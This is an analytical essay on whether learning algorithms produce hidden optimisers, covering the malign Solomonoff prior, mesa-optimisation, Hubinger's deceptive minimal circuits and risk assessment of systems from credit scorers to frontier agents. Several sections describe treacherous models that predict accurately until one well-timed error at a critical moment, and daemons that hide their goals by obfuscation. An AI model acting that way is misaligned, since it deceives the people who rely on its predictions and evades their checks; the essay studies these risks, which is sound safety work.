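*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) presents a version of the argument that doesn't need a universal prior. In its example, humanity has to choose between going to war with an alien civilisation and accepting its territorial demands. People ask a superintelligent predictor which choice their president will approve of ten years later. By normal reasoning, humanity would win the war, and the president would approve.

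But the predictor also reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because such moments are rare in reality and take little compute to simulate. The likely purpose of the simulation is to influence predictors like itself in the real world. It judges that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so they would show it an approving president after a surrender and a disapproving one after a war. It therefore predicts that surrender will turn out better, and humanity surrenders.

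In this story the simulators gain influence by running many simulations, while in the Solomonoff version they may run only one and gain influence because a short program describes it. Matolcsi considers the two arguments otherwise equivalent.

He thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability without considering what is at stake in each case. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the war is simulated, but a million times more is at stake if it is real. Weighted by the stakes, the real case counts for 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 and the simulated case for 0.99, so people should decide as if the war were real. Even if the predictor's probabilities are correct, they don't include the stakes.

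If Matolcsi is right, excluding simulated worlds from a hypothesis space wouldn't prevent the problem. A single model could cause it if it could reason about simulators and output its prediction of its next observation. A reviewer of Xu's essay similarly argued that the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning ability. Matolcsi thinks the problem probably won't matter in the real world in the medium term, because there are more ordinary reasons not to trust such a predictor.

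### Cut-off induction and well-timed errors

A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested limiting both the length and the running time of programs. The resulting method, cut-off induction, gives equal weight to all programs of N bits and stops each after T steps, so a computer can run it in principle. It still favours short programs. If the machine ignores anything after the end of a program, a K-bit program has 2^(N−K) possible endings, so its copies make up 2^−K of the total. The earlier bound therefore still applies, and total loss exceeds that of any K-bit predictor within the time limit by at most K bits.

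Another commenter pointed out that the time limit would usually exclude simulations of our universe, because they take too much computation. It would probably exclude the slow simulated worlds in Christiano's argument for the same reason, but it could still allow fast, general-purpose learning programs with their own goals. A program that learns about a complicated world from data can be much shorter than a full description of that world, so it might gain a lot of weight. The first commenter doubted this, because a program that finds a good predictor and then runs it is hardly ever the shortest way to write that predictor.

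They also disagreed about whether the error bound would make such programs harmless. The sceptic offered "maybe" $400 for a post explaining how it could. Suppose the best honest predictor is 1,000 bits long and makes no errors. Cut-off induction then loses at most 1,000 bits over a million predictions, an average of 0.001 bits each. But giving the true outcome a chance of only 1 in 1,024 adds only 10 bits to the loss. A program with its own goals could predict perfectly for years and then make one such error at a critical moment. Its weight would fall sharply afterwards, but by then people might have made an irreversible decision.

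The sceptic is right that the bound doesn't rule this out. The bound does rule out harm that depends on a long series of bad predictions, provided people later observe the events predicted. Suppose people ask what would happen if they signed a treaty, and they decide not to sign because they receive a false warning. They never find out what signing would have led to, so the false prediction adds nothing to the measured loss.

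### A learner that asks for help

Michael Cohen and co-authors designed an imitation learner that deals with well-timed errors more directly. It compares what its highest-weighted hypotheses predict a human demonstrator would do, acts if the predictions match, and otherwise queries the demonstrator. A treacherous hypothesis therefore can't cause harm by itself as long as an accurate one is also among the highest-weighted, because their predictions will differ when the treacherous one makes its harmful error.

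However, the learner may have to ask many questions. Suppose for simplicity that the demonstrator never acts at random and the learner considers every hypothesis with a starting weight of at least 2⁻²⁰. There are at most 2²⁰ (about a million) of these, and each disagreement eliminates at least one, so the learner asks at most about a million questions. It makes no mistakes if the correct hypothesis is among those it considers. If it followed the weighted majority instead, it would make at most 20 mistakes, because each would eliminate at least half the remaining weight. But a treacherous hypothesis might be able to determine when one of those mistakes happened.

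The number of questions the learner needs depends on how much weight the treacherous hypotheses have compared with the correct one. If they have 2¹⁰⁰ times as much, the learner might need up to 2¹⁰⁰ questions. One critic thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was at least this large. A malign program only 100 bits shorter than the shortest honest one would produce this ratio. Whether this defence is practical therefore also depends on the difference in length, which Christiano's argument leaves unknown.

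The problem is harder when demonstrators act partly at random, because a treacherous hypothesis could slightly change the odds of an action instead of making an obvious error. The critic expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio in that case.

The method also needs several hypotheses to compare, whereas training a neural network usually produces a single model. Developers could train and run several models, but this would multiply the computation needed for every decision, and the comparison would help only if at least one model disagreed with a treacherous one at the critical moment.

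## Whether the learning algorithm selects an optimiser: simplicity, speed and reachability

Even if a class contains optimisers, whether the learner returns one depends on its inductive bias. Suppose a million models in the class fit the training data perfectly and 1,000 of them run a search. A learner that picks one of the million at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning an optimiser. A learner that always picks the shortest model will return an optimiser if that model runs a search, and a learner that always picks the fastest may never return one.

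The task matters too, because models that search may score better than models that don't.

### When search improves the score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* includes a toy model of this. Training can spend its effort on tuning a model's behaviour directly or on building a model that searches. The toy model assumes that the learner chooses the amount of search, x, that maximises

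(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

- P is the total optimisation power of training, in bits, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- N is the number of different situations the model faces, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- x is the optimisation power, in bits, that the model itself applies in each situation.
- f(x) is the optimisation power that training must spend to find a model capable of x bits of search.

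Training uses f(x) of its P bits to build the model's search, which leaves P − f(x) bits for tuning. Training has to spread these over N situations, so each gets (P − f(x))/N bits. The model's own search isn't divided in this way, because the model runs it again in each situation.

The paper doesn't specify f, so suppose that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. The best x is then N/2, as long as f(N/2) is no more than P.

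| Situations (N) | Best x | Total bits per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With two situations, search adds almost nothing. With 1,000, the formula gives a best x of 500, but that would require 250,000 bits. Training only has enough bits for x = 100, which leaves none for tuning, yet each situation still gets ten times as much optimisation as it would without search.

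The model also has to run the search. If it tries candidates one by one, 50 bits of optimisation takes about 10¹⁵ candidates per answer. Hubinger and colleagues note that limited computing power limits x. If x can be at most 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, the total at N = 100 is 109 instead of 125, only 9% better than with no search. At N = 1,000 it is 19.9, still about double the total with no search.

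### What the toy model leaves out

Search may require a fixed minimum number of bits before training gets any benefit from it, because a search that is missing its scoring step is useless. If this minimum adds 2,500 bits to f(x) for any x above zero, search is no longer worthwhile when there are fewer than 100 situations.

The assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy is even more important. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. Suppose half the tuning helps in every situation and the other half is divided among them. With 100 situations and no search, each situation then gets 5,050 bits instead of 100. The best amount of search falls from 50 bits to about 1, and that search adds only half a bit to the total.

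Rohin Shah criticised the assumption that f(x) doesn't depend on N. The assumption rested on the claim that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment. Shah called this claim "blatantly false" unless "optimiser" means only idealised agents that consider every possible program, a definition that would exclude people. A practical optimiser needs built-in knowledge of its environment, or it has to repeat work that training has already done. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is hard in general but easy if the links never form a loop, so an optimiser that knows there are no loops can use a much faster method.

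The toy model can include this knowledge. If each bit of search needs half a bit of separate knowledge about every situation, then f(x) = x² + 0.5Nx. At N = 100, the best x falls from 50 to 25 and the total from 125 to 106.25. If each bit of search needs a full bit of knowledge per situation, search never increases the total, however varied the environment is.

One of the paper's authors replied that environments probably differ more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard it is to find an optimiser. He agreed that f(x) couldn't be completely independent of the environment, and the footnote now says "relatively independent". Shah said he had the opposite intuition "quite strongly". Which view is right depends on how much of the knowledge that an optimiser needs applies to many situations. A chess program needs to store the rules only once because they apply to every position,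 but a doctor's knowledge of one disease may be little help with the next.

Shah also pointed out that AlphaZero's search works so well because its programmers gave it a perfect simulator of the game. The best-known systems for the video games Dota and StarCraft did not use AlphaZero's approach, and most of their optimisation seemed to happen during training. This is evidence that a varied environment isn't enough to make search worthwhile if a model can't predict the results of its actions. However, those networks may have done some searching internally.

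Training on human behaviour might make an optimiser easier to find. Hubinger and colleagues argue that predicting people requires reasoning about optimisation, and that a model could reuse the same machinery to optimise for itself, though one of them called the argument "pretty speculative". A commenter tested it by replacing "optimisation" with other words. Being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesise, and a system that can reason about arithmetic may or may not be able to do sums. The argument is most convincing when a model predicts what someone will choose by working out which choice is best for that person, since that calculation is already a search.

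### Penalties on length and running time

If several models score equally well, a penalty on length tends to favour those that search, because a short search program can replace a long list of answers. A penalty on running time tends to favour those that don't. Hubinger and colleagues describe an optimiser as a model that takes over some of the optimisation from the learning algorithm. Under a time penalty, it is better to do that work once, during training, and store the results as heuristics.

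In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the approximations to Solomonoff induction. A simple prior of this kind gives a weight of 2^−l ÷ t to a program that is l bits long and runs for t steps. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

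This penalty is mild. The earlier maze solver takes about 100 times as many steps as reading out a stored route, which adds only 6.6 bits to its penalty, while it is about 13,450 bits shorter. A penalty proportional to running time can be much harsher, and at one bit per 50 steps it would favour the stored route.

The speed prior matters more for programs that simulate whole worlds, as in the malign prior argument. It penalises a simulation that takes 10⁶⁰ steps by about 200 bits. A benign program would incur a similar penalty if it simulated our universe from the beginning, but a smaller one if it used a quicker way to predict the data.

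A prior can also combine a penalty on program length with a fixed time limit, as cut-off induction does. Any search that finishes within the limit then incurs no penalty for its running time. Ordinary neural networks are closer to this than to a speed prior. A fixed-depth network takes the same number of steps whatever its weights are, so training does not favour weights for reaching the answer sooner. However, a language model that writes out its reasoning runs for longer when its answer is longer, so its developers can penalise running time by penalising long answers.

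Memory weakens the pressure against search. Hubinger and colleagues expect optimisers to be more likely in models that can save intermediate results and return to them later, because such models don't have to finish every computation before they produce an output.

A time penalty strong enough to exclude search could also exclude the most accurate models, since some predictions take a lot of computation. If the task is to imitate a person, the model may need so much computation to represent human thinking that adding a search would increase the penalty only slightly. If an optimiser arises anyway, the penalty may favour one with a crude objective, because evaluating the true objective takes longer.

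### Whether the smallest circuit can be a daemon

Hubinger and colleagues make the "speculative conjecture" that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimiser. This seems too strong under the structural definition. If the task is to return the highest-scoring of 1,024 listed candidates, even the smallest circuit presumably has to compare their scores.

The conjecture comes from a narrower question about "daemons" in *Open question* (Christiano, 2018). A daemon here is an agent that performs a task only as a means to its own ends. For example, it might predict accurately because it has worked out that only accurate predictors survive, and stop predicting accurately once that is no longer true. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, but suspected that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves a daemon.

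Intuitively, a daemon wastes computation. Suppose a circuit has a million gates, of which 900,000 make predictions and 100,000 compute whether predicting well serves the daemon's goals. If the answer is always yes, a designer could replace those 100,000 gates with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would make the same predictions and have no mechanism for deciding to stop predicting well, so the original wasn't the smallest circuit that makes those predictions.

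However, the two parts may not be separable. Christiano notes that someone could cryptographically obfuscate a daemon, scrambling the circuit so that nobody can tell which gates do what. No efficient procedure could then turn the circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. This rules out the most natural kind of proof, which would show how to shrink any given daemon.

It doesn't show that any smallest circuit is a daemon. A smaller circuit can exist even if nobody can find it efficiently, and obfuscation usually adds many gates, so an obfuscated daemon is unlikely to be the smallest circuit. Christiano also lacked precise definitions of "daemon" and "optimisation", so he had no exact statement to prove.

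He thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods are strongly biased towards simplicity. But it is a clean test of whether penalising computation could prevent hidden goals.

### Hubinger's argument from learning inside the circuit

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) argues that such a penalty isn't enough. He uses "deceptive" broadly, for any model that behaves well in training and then fails in a harmful way. One might hope that selecting for speed would remove deceptive models, because they have to spend extra time checking whether training is over.

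His argument concerns tasks in which the circuit has to learn something new each time, such as "classify this image according to this training data". The circuit could store a classifier for every possible set of training data. If each classifier takes 10,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes 50 million, storing the classifiers takes fewer gates as long as there are fewer than 5,000 sets. Beyond that, the smallest circuit is one that trains a classifier on the data it receives and then runs it.

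Suppose the learning procedure finds a deceptive policy on one of these tasks. Hubinger merges all the tasks into one, which begins each time with one of the originals chosen at random. The smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the merged task is the same circuit that reached it on the original set of tasks. It still runs the deceptive policy when that task comes up, so there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

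The argument works because a fast learning procedure doesn't have to produce a fast policy. The penalty applies to the whole circuit, including the learning procedure, but the learning procedure may select policies for simplicity. Hubinger calls this problem "forwarding the guarantee". A circuit that searched only for other minimal circuits might avoid it, but he knew of no training objective that would produce such a circuit.

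The proof assumes most of what is in dispute. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task is also deceptive. The two problems are therefore equivalent, and both remain open. A commenter observed that the proof never uses the premise that the circuit searches, and that it would work equally well for any property other than deception. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than it needed to be, but said that search gives a plausible reason why the assumption might be true.

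Another commenter doubted that the smallest or fastest solution would involve learning at all. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know. It could detect which task it has and apply excellent heuristics for it. Hubinger replied that some sets of tasks are too large for this, such as finding the minimum of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. He would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent there. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would fail on an infinite set but still expected good heuristics to do better than learning.

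Hubinger's example is convincing as far as it goes, since a network that can fit any set of data points probably needs some fitting procedure. But fitting a curve is far from finding a policy with its own aims. The argument also needs a reason for the deceptive policy to survive the scoring. One possible reason is that an average score can hide a rare failure. If there are 1,000 equally likely tasks and the circuit must score 99% on average, complete failure on one task lowers the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. If the circuit has to score perfectly on every task, the harm must be something the score doesn't measure.

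A penalty on computation doesn't automatically protect whatever a model learns while it runs. We don't know whether any natural task has a smallest circuit that is deceptive.

### Reaching a search by small steps

Gradient descent can reach a model only through a series of small changes. Like every other practical learner, it doesn't examine every model and return the shortest or fastest. Hubinger and colleagues call a model reachable if a path of approximately steady improvement leads to it. They expect optimisers to be hard to reach, because a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before the algorithm improves the score.

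For instance, suppose a search needs one part to generate candidates, one to evaluate them and one to pick the best. Each part has a strength between 0 and 1, and the search improves the model's score by the product of the three strengths. Training uses weight decay, which shrinks each strength at a rate of 0.1 times its current value.

If all three strengths start at 0.01, the gradient increasing each one is the product of the other two, 0.0001. Weight decay reduces each strength with a force of 0.001, ten times as large, so all three shrink towards zero even though a complete search would improve the score by 1. But if two of the parts are already close to full strength, the gradient on the third is close to 1, and training quickly builds the third part.

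Reachability therefore depends on whether the parts are useful on their own. Some clearly are, since estimating who is winning helps a chess network even if it never compares moves. A network that predicts the opponent's reply also has part of what it needs to look ahead.

Training should find a network that gradually improves a single answer much more easily than one that compares many candidates. In the earlier regression example, each extra attention layer halves the remaining error, which lowers the training loss at every stage. This fits the experiments on trained networks, where the best evidence of internal optimisation comes from networks that refine an estimate or extend a route one square at a time.

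The hash game is at the other extreme. A network with enough layers could compute SHA-256 for several sequences of moves and choose a winning one, and it would score much better than any heuristic. But a circuit that gets an early step of the hash wrong predicts the result no better than chance, so training gets almost no signal until nearly the whole circuit is correct. Gradient descent would therefore almost certainly never find the optimiser, even though the class contains it.

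Random variation in training can carry a model through a short series of changes that don't improve its performance. Hubinger and colleagues argue that larger models also make search more reachable, because they can implement a broader range of algorithms, which gives training more opportunities to find one that performs search. Neither is likely to help with something like SHA-256, where almost the entire circuit must be in place before performance improves.

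Evolution, which did produce optimisers, also differs from gradient descent in that it selects DNA, which determines the structure of the brain only indirectly. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution strongly favours compact rules for building a brain that can work things out for itself. Gradient descent sets each weight directly and has no such bottleneck. Evolution is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears.

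### How strongly networks prefer simple functions

Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, even without an explicit penalty for complexity. Sterkenburg describes experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on fully connected ReLU networks that compute Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. The researchers drew weights at random and recorded how often each function appeared. A function's probability was roughly 2 to the power of minus its complexity, whichever distribution they drew the weights from.

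With seven binary inputs, for example, there are 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible yes-or-no functions. If all functions were equally likely, the function that always answers "no" would appear about once in 3 × 10³⁸ draws. A bias that halves a function's probability for each extra bit of complexity makes simple functions like this one far more common.

This looks very similar to the universal prior, but Mingard and colleagues used a different measure of complexity, based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated patterns. This measure can differ greatly from program length. For example, a short program can print as many binary digits of pi as we like, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor can barely shorten them.

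The difference matters for optimisers because a search program can be short while its outputs have no obvious repetition, as with the winning moves in the hash game. The universal prior gives such a program a large weight, but a prior that follows Lempel-Ziv complexity does not. The experiments are therefore good evidence of a preference for regular functions, but weak evidence of a preference for short search programs.

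They also measured what random weights produce, which may differ from what gradient descent finds. Sterkenburg objects more generally to comparisons with Solomonoff induction, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's method under some choice of universal machine and resource limits. Calling a network such an approximation therefore explains little about which functions it prefers. He recommends studying the particular biases of each method and the data they suit.

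### What small weights correspond to

Recent theoretical work on weight decay does this for several kinds of network. The longer weight decay acts, the more it favours networks with small weights, so it matters which functions such networks can compute.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies looped transformers with fixed-precision weights and a context that grows as they run. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat proves that the smallest total size of the weights needed to compute the function, measured in units of the precision, approaches K ÷ log₂ K as K grows.

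The logarithm arises because the positions of the nonzero weights carry information. Specifying the position of a nonzero entry in a large, sparse matrix can take many bits, so a network can store several bits of a program in each nonzero weight. The formula holds only in the limit. For a program of a million bits, it gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, but the matrix in Musat's construction needs about 375,000 nonzero weights, plus a circuit to read them.

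Other results give different measures for other architectures. According to Musat, Jacot (2025) relates the smallest weights of a ResNet, a deep feed-forward network with shortcuts between layers, to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the same function. A second paper by Mingard and colleagues relates the complexity of two-layer networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1 to the shortest formula in disjunctive normal form, which lists the combinations of inputs that produce a "yes".

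| Network | What small weights favour | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, weights of −1, 0 or 1 | A short list of cases | Very high: comparing two 32-bit numbers takes more than two billion cases |
| Deep feed-forward network | A small circuit | Every operation in the search counts |
| Looped transformer | A short program | Only the instructions count, however long they run |

The figure in the first row follows from the argument used earlier for decision trees. There are 2³¹ pairs of numbers that differ only in the last bit, which is 1 in the first number and 0 in the second. Each pair needs its own case, because a case that covered two of them would also cover a pair in which the first number is smaller.

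Weight decay can therefore penalise length in one network and computation in another. A looped network reuses the same weights for every candidate, so weight decay favours short search programs, for the same reason that the universal prior does. In a feed-forward network, it favours small circuits, because repeating an operation at a new depth requires separate weights. Christiano's question is therefore a better guide to feed-forward networks than Solomonoff induction. Real language models are somewhere in between, because they have many different layers but reuse all of them for every token they write.

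All these results concern the best possible weights. Musat stresses that his theorem covers only global optima and doesn't describe training, so training may still be unable to reach a short program with small weights.

### How far reasoning about Solomonoff induction transfers

Solomonoff induction weighs every program, so comparing it more closely with neural networks requires a prior over all the networks in a class. Musat found that random weights don't reproduce the universal prior in very large looped networks. If each weight is drawn independently, either almost no networks have small weights or almost all of them never produce output. These results are partial, and Musat leaves open whether networks with large weights could still give a useful prior over programs.

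*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves an error bound that resembles Solomonoff's. It applies to an idealised learner that considers all weight settings within some range and updates their probabilities as data arrive. The bound uses the fraction of weight settings that behave almost like a given good predictor, in place of program length. If that fraction is one in 2^1,000, the learner loses at most about 1,000 bits more than the good predictor does, plus a small allowance for each prediction. The bound doesn't assume that future data resemble past data.

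Optimisers could score very differently on this measure than on program length. Suppose a search circuit works only if each of 1,000 weights falls within an interval one thousandth as wide as its possible range. About one in 2^10,000 settings would satisfy this, even if a program for the same search takes only 2,400 bits. A circuit that tolerates errors, or that can be implemented in many different ways, would occupy a much larger fraction of the settings.

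In an earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, Bushnaq suggested that this kind of learning on recurrent networks is equivalent to Solomonoff induction with limits on program length, time and memory. In the later essay he splits this into two conjectures. He expects a learner based on programs to do nearly as well as one based on networks, because programs can simulate networks. He thinks the reverse is probably false for many architectures. He had hoped it would hold for any network that can simulate a computer with limited resources, such as a transformer with a chain of thought, but found this harder to prove than he expected.

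Training data can also bring a network closer to Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs. They proved that a network's predictions would converge on Solomonoff's if the data were unlimited, the network could represent those predictions and the training method could find them. They call the last two assumptions unrealistic. In their experiments, larger models did better, and large transformers transferred what they had learned to other tasks. This is evidence that varied data encourage general prediction strategies, but it doesn't show that those strategies involve search.

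Developers could also build a preference for short programs into training. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) constructs training objectives for transformers that, when minimised, give compression approaching the theoretical optimum as resources grow. Training that successfully minimised such an objective would favour a short search program much more strongly than ordinary network training does.

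Even then, the result would depend on what counts as short. According to Musat, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proposes measuring program length relative to all the information that already exists. A program that can call an existing planning library needs only a few bits to start a search, so this baseline could make optimisers count as much shorter.

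The claim that compression can favour search therefore applies to some networks, mainly those that reuse their weights many times and train under pressure to keep them small. The malign prior argument applies much less well. It depends on programs that simulate a world for long enough to produce intelligent agents, which would take vastly more sequential steps than a language model has. A trained model could still reason about who uses its predictions and why, but it would have to learn to do so from its data, within the computation it has.

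## Judging the risk of a given learning algorithm

To judge a particular system, it isn't enough to know whether its hypothesis space contains an optimiser. An assessor also needs to know how much search the system could do, whether training would favour search, and what the output can change. The following order works for most systems:

1. Draw the boundary. Include any frozen network that computes features, memory, tools, code that picks among outputs, and any process that retrains the model on the results.
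2. Fix the test for an optimiser, such as the structural definition, and apply it to everything inside the boundary.
3. Count the operations available per answer, and the longest chain of operations that must happen in sequence.
4. Compare both numbers with the cost of the smallest search that would matter.
5. Ask whether the task and the learner's inductive bias reward search.
6. Ask what the output can affect, including people's behaviour and the model's own future training data.

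A clear "no" at step 4 usually makes step 5 unnecessary. Step 6 always applies, because a model can do harm without searching.

### The smallest search that would matter

Suppose we worry that a system might compare 1,000 plans of 20 actions each by predicting their effects. If predicting the effect of one action takes a million operations in ten sequential layers, the search takes 1,000 × 20 × 1 million = 20 billion operations. The system can evaluate the plans in parallel, but it must work through the actions in each plan in order. The search therefore needs at least 200 sequential layers for prediction and ten rounds of comparison, or 210 steps in total. Choosing the best of the 1,000 plans amounts to about 10 bits of optimisation.

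The figure of a million operations is a guess, and it strongly affects the total. Predicting the next position in a board game takes far fewer operations, and predicting how a colleague would react to an email probably takes far more. An assessor should repeat the calculation with a figure a hundred times smaller to see whether the verdict changes.

### A credit scorer and a thousand trees

A logistic regression with 50 features multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the applicant will default. This takes about 100 operations, and the search above takes 200 million times as many. The conversion lets the model make one soft comparison between two weighted sums, which a linear model can't do. But its 51 parameters are far too few to predict the effects of plans.

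The bank's own software may still select applicants, for example by lending to the 100 with the lowest predicted risk out of 1,000. The bank also never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so retraining may leave a mistaken rejection uncorrected for years. These are real problems, but neither involves a hidden goal.

The earlier boosted model, with 1,000 trees of depth 6, uses about 7,000 operations per prediction. The search would need almost three million times as many. When the model scores single cases, such as insurance claims, the conclusion is the same as for the credit scorer.

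The assessment changes if the trees act repeatedly. Suppose an online shop uses them to raise or lower a price every hour, and their inputs include the last price change and whether profit rose afterwards. One small tree can implement the rule "if profit rose, move the price the same way again; if not, reverse". If profit is 100 − (price − 14)² and the price starts at 10 and rises by 1 each hour, profit goes from 84 to 91, 96, 99 and 100. The next increase lowers profit to 99, so the tree lowers the price. After that, the price stays within 1 of 14, the most profitable price.

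The tree makes only two tests per decision, but together with the sales records and the hourly loop it searches for higher profit. It doesn't need to predict how customers will react, because it tries each price on them and reads the result. Counting operations would not have revealed this search, because a year of hourly decisions by all 1,000 trees takes about 61 million operations, over 300 times fewer than the search in step 4.

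Whether training would find such a rule depends on the training objective. Boosting on fixed sales records rewards accurate predictions, not experimenting with prices. A training process that scored a whole year of pricing by total profit would reward the rule.

### A small network applied repeatedly

A network the size of the Tiny Recursive Model has two layers and 7 million parameters. If it runs 40 times on a Sudoku grid and uses each parameter once per cell, it does 7 million × 81 × 40 multiplications, or about 23 billion. This is slightly more than the search over plans requires. But its longest chain of sequential steps is only 80 layers, so it couldn't work through 20 actions that take ten layers each, which would need 200.

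Solving a Sudoku takes much less. If each run made one guess, checked it and undid it when it failed, 40 runs would be enough for a short trial-and-error search. The task rewards getting every cell right, which favours networks that can recover from wrong guesses. But simple elimination might also solve the puzzle, so we can't tell from the task whether the network searches.

Whether the network is an optimiser makes little difference to the risk, because it outputs a filled grid and any objective it has concerns only the grid. Anyone using the same design to schedule hospital operations would need to reassess the risk.

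### A frontier language model with tools

According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can read a million tokens and write up to 128,000 in one response. If such a model has 100 layers and uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a full-length response passes through 12.8 million layers in sequence and takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, 640,000 times as many as the search over plans needs. With tools, the model can also write a search program and run it on an ordinary computer, so the whole system can certainly contain an optimiser. It is much harder to tell whether the network itself compares plans by a lasting goal of its own.

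The length of the tasks that agents complete roughly indicates how much dependent work they can sustain. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by the time a human expert would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. This measures task difficulty rather than the agent's running time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published an update in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

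The horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

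Agents do less well on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam applies a stricter standard of 80% success to company data. The resulting task lengths are only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

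Even the lower estimates allow extensive search. An agent that completes a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks can carry out far more than 210 dependent steps. The disagreement is about how reliably agents finish such tasks. A longer time horizon also wouldn't prove that the network searches internally, because METR scores what an agent achieves, not the algorithm behind it.

Training probably rewards search in some areas. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Any internal search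 that training has produced is therefore likely to be strongest on tasks that already have a clear objective.

Through its output, an agent with tools can change files, run code, contact people and affect the training of later models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check this properly. Naam cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. But if the METR estimate is even roughly right, the system's boundary has to include the models it helps to build.

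### A search over all programs within limits

The last case is an idealised learner that runs every program of up to 10,000 bits for at most a trillion steps each and returns the shortest one that fits the data. Nobody could run it, because there are more than 10³⁰¹⁰ such programs.

This class certainly contains optimisers. On a machine that runs Python directly, it includes the 2,400-bit maze solver, and a trillion steps is 50 times what the search over plans needs. Whether the learner returns an optimiser depends on the data. If every rent in the letting agent's records is exactly 12 times the area plus 300, the learner returns something like that formula. If the data are a hundred large mazes with their solutions, it can't return a program that stores the routes, which take nearly 1.6 million bits, so it would have to return one that works them out.

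As with cut-off induction, the time limit excludes slow simulated universes but not a fast learning program that has its own goal and makes a well-timed error. Nobody knows whether such a program would ever be the shortest one that fits realistic data.

| System | Operations per answer | Longest chain | Contains an optimiser? | Risk from a hidden goal, and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorer, 50 features | 100 | 8 steps | No | Negligible; very high confidence |
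| 1,000 trees scoring single cases | 7,000 | 16 steps | No, in ordinary use | Negligible; high confidence |
| The same trees acting repeatedly | 7,000 per decision | Grows with each decision | The loop can be one | Low, but it can exploit customers openly; moderate confidence |
| Small network on puzzles | 23 billion | 80 layers | Possibly, for puzzles only | Very low; high confidence, because of the limited output |
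| Frontier model with scratchpad and tools | 1.3 × 10¹⁶, plus tools | 12.8 million layers, plus tools | Yes, at least through its tools | Potentially severe; low confidence about its goals |
| Search over bounded programs | Up to a trillion | Up to a trillion steps | The class does; the result depends on the data | Unknown if people act on its predictions; low confidence |

### Where such judgements go wrong

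An assessor can easily miss a risk by examining only one component of a system. The pricing tree looks harmless on its own, as does a 24-entry rule table without its tape. The opposite mistake is to attribute everything a system does to the model. A language model that calls a route-planning program is part of a system that searches, but the call is not evidence that the network has a goal of its own.

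People can also misread a theorem about inputs of every size as a limit on a particular model. Despite the theorems on the limits of fixed-depth transformers, for instance, a transformer with 32 layers is deep enough, by Merrill and Sabharwal's calculation, to find out whether a robot has a clear route through a warehouse with 100 junctions. People make the reverse error when they apply a proof of Turing completeness to a model with fixed memory.

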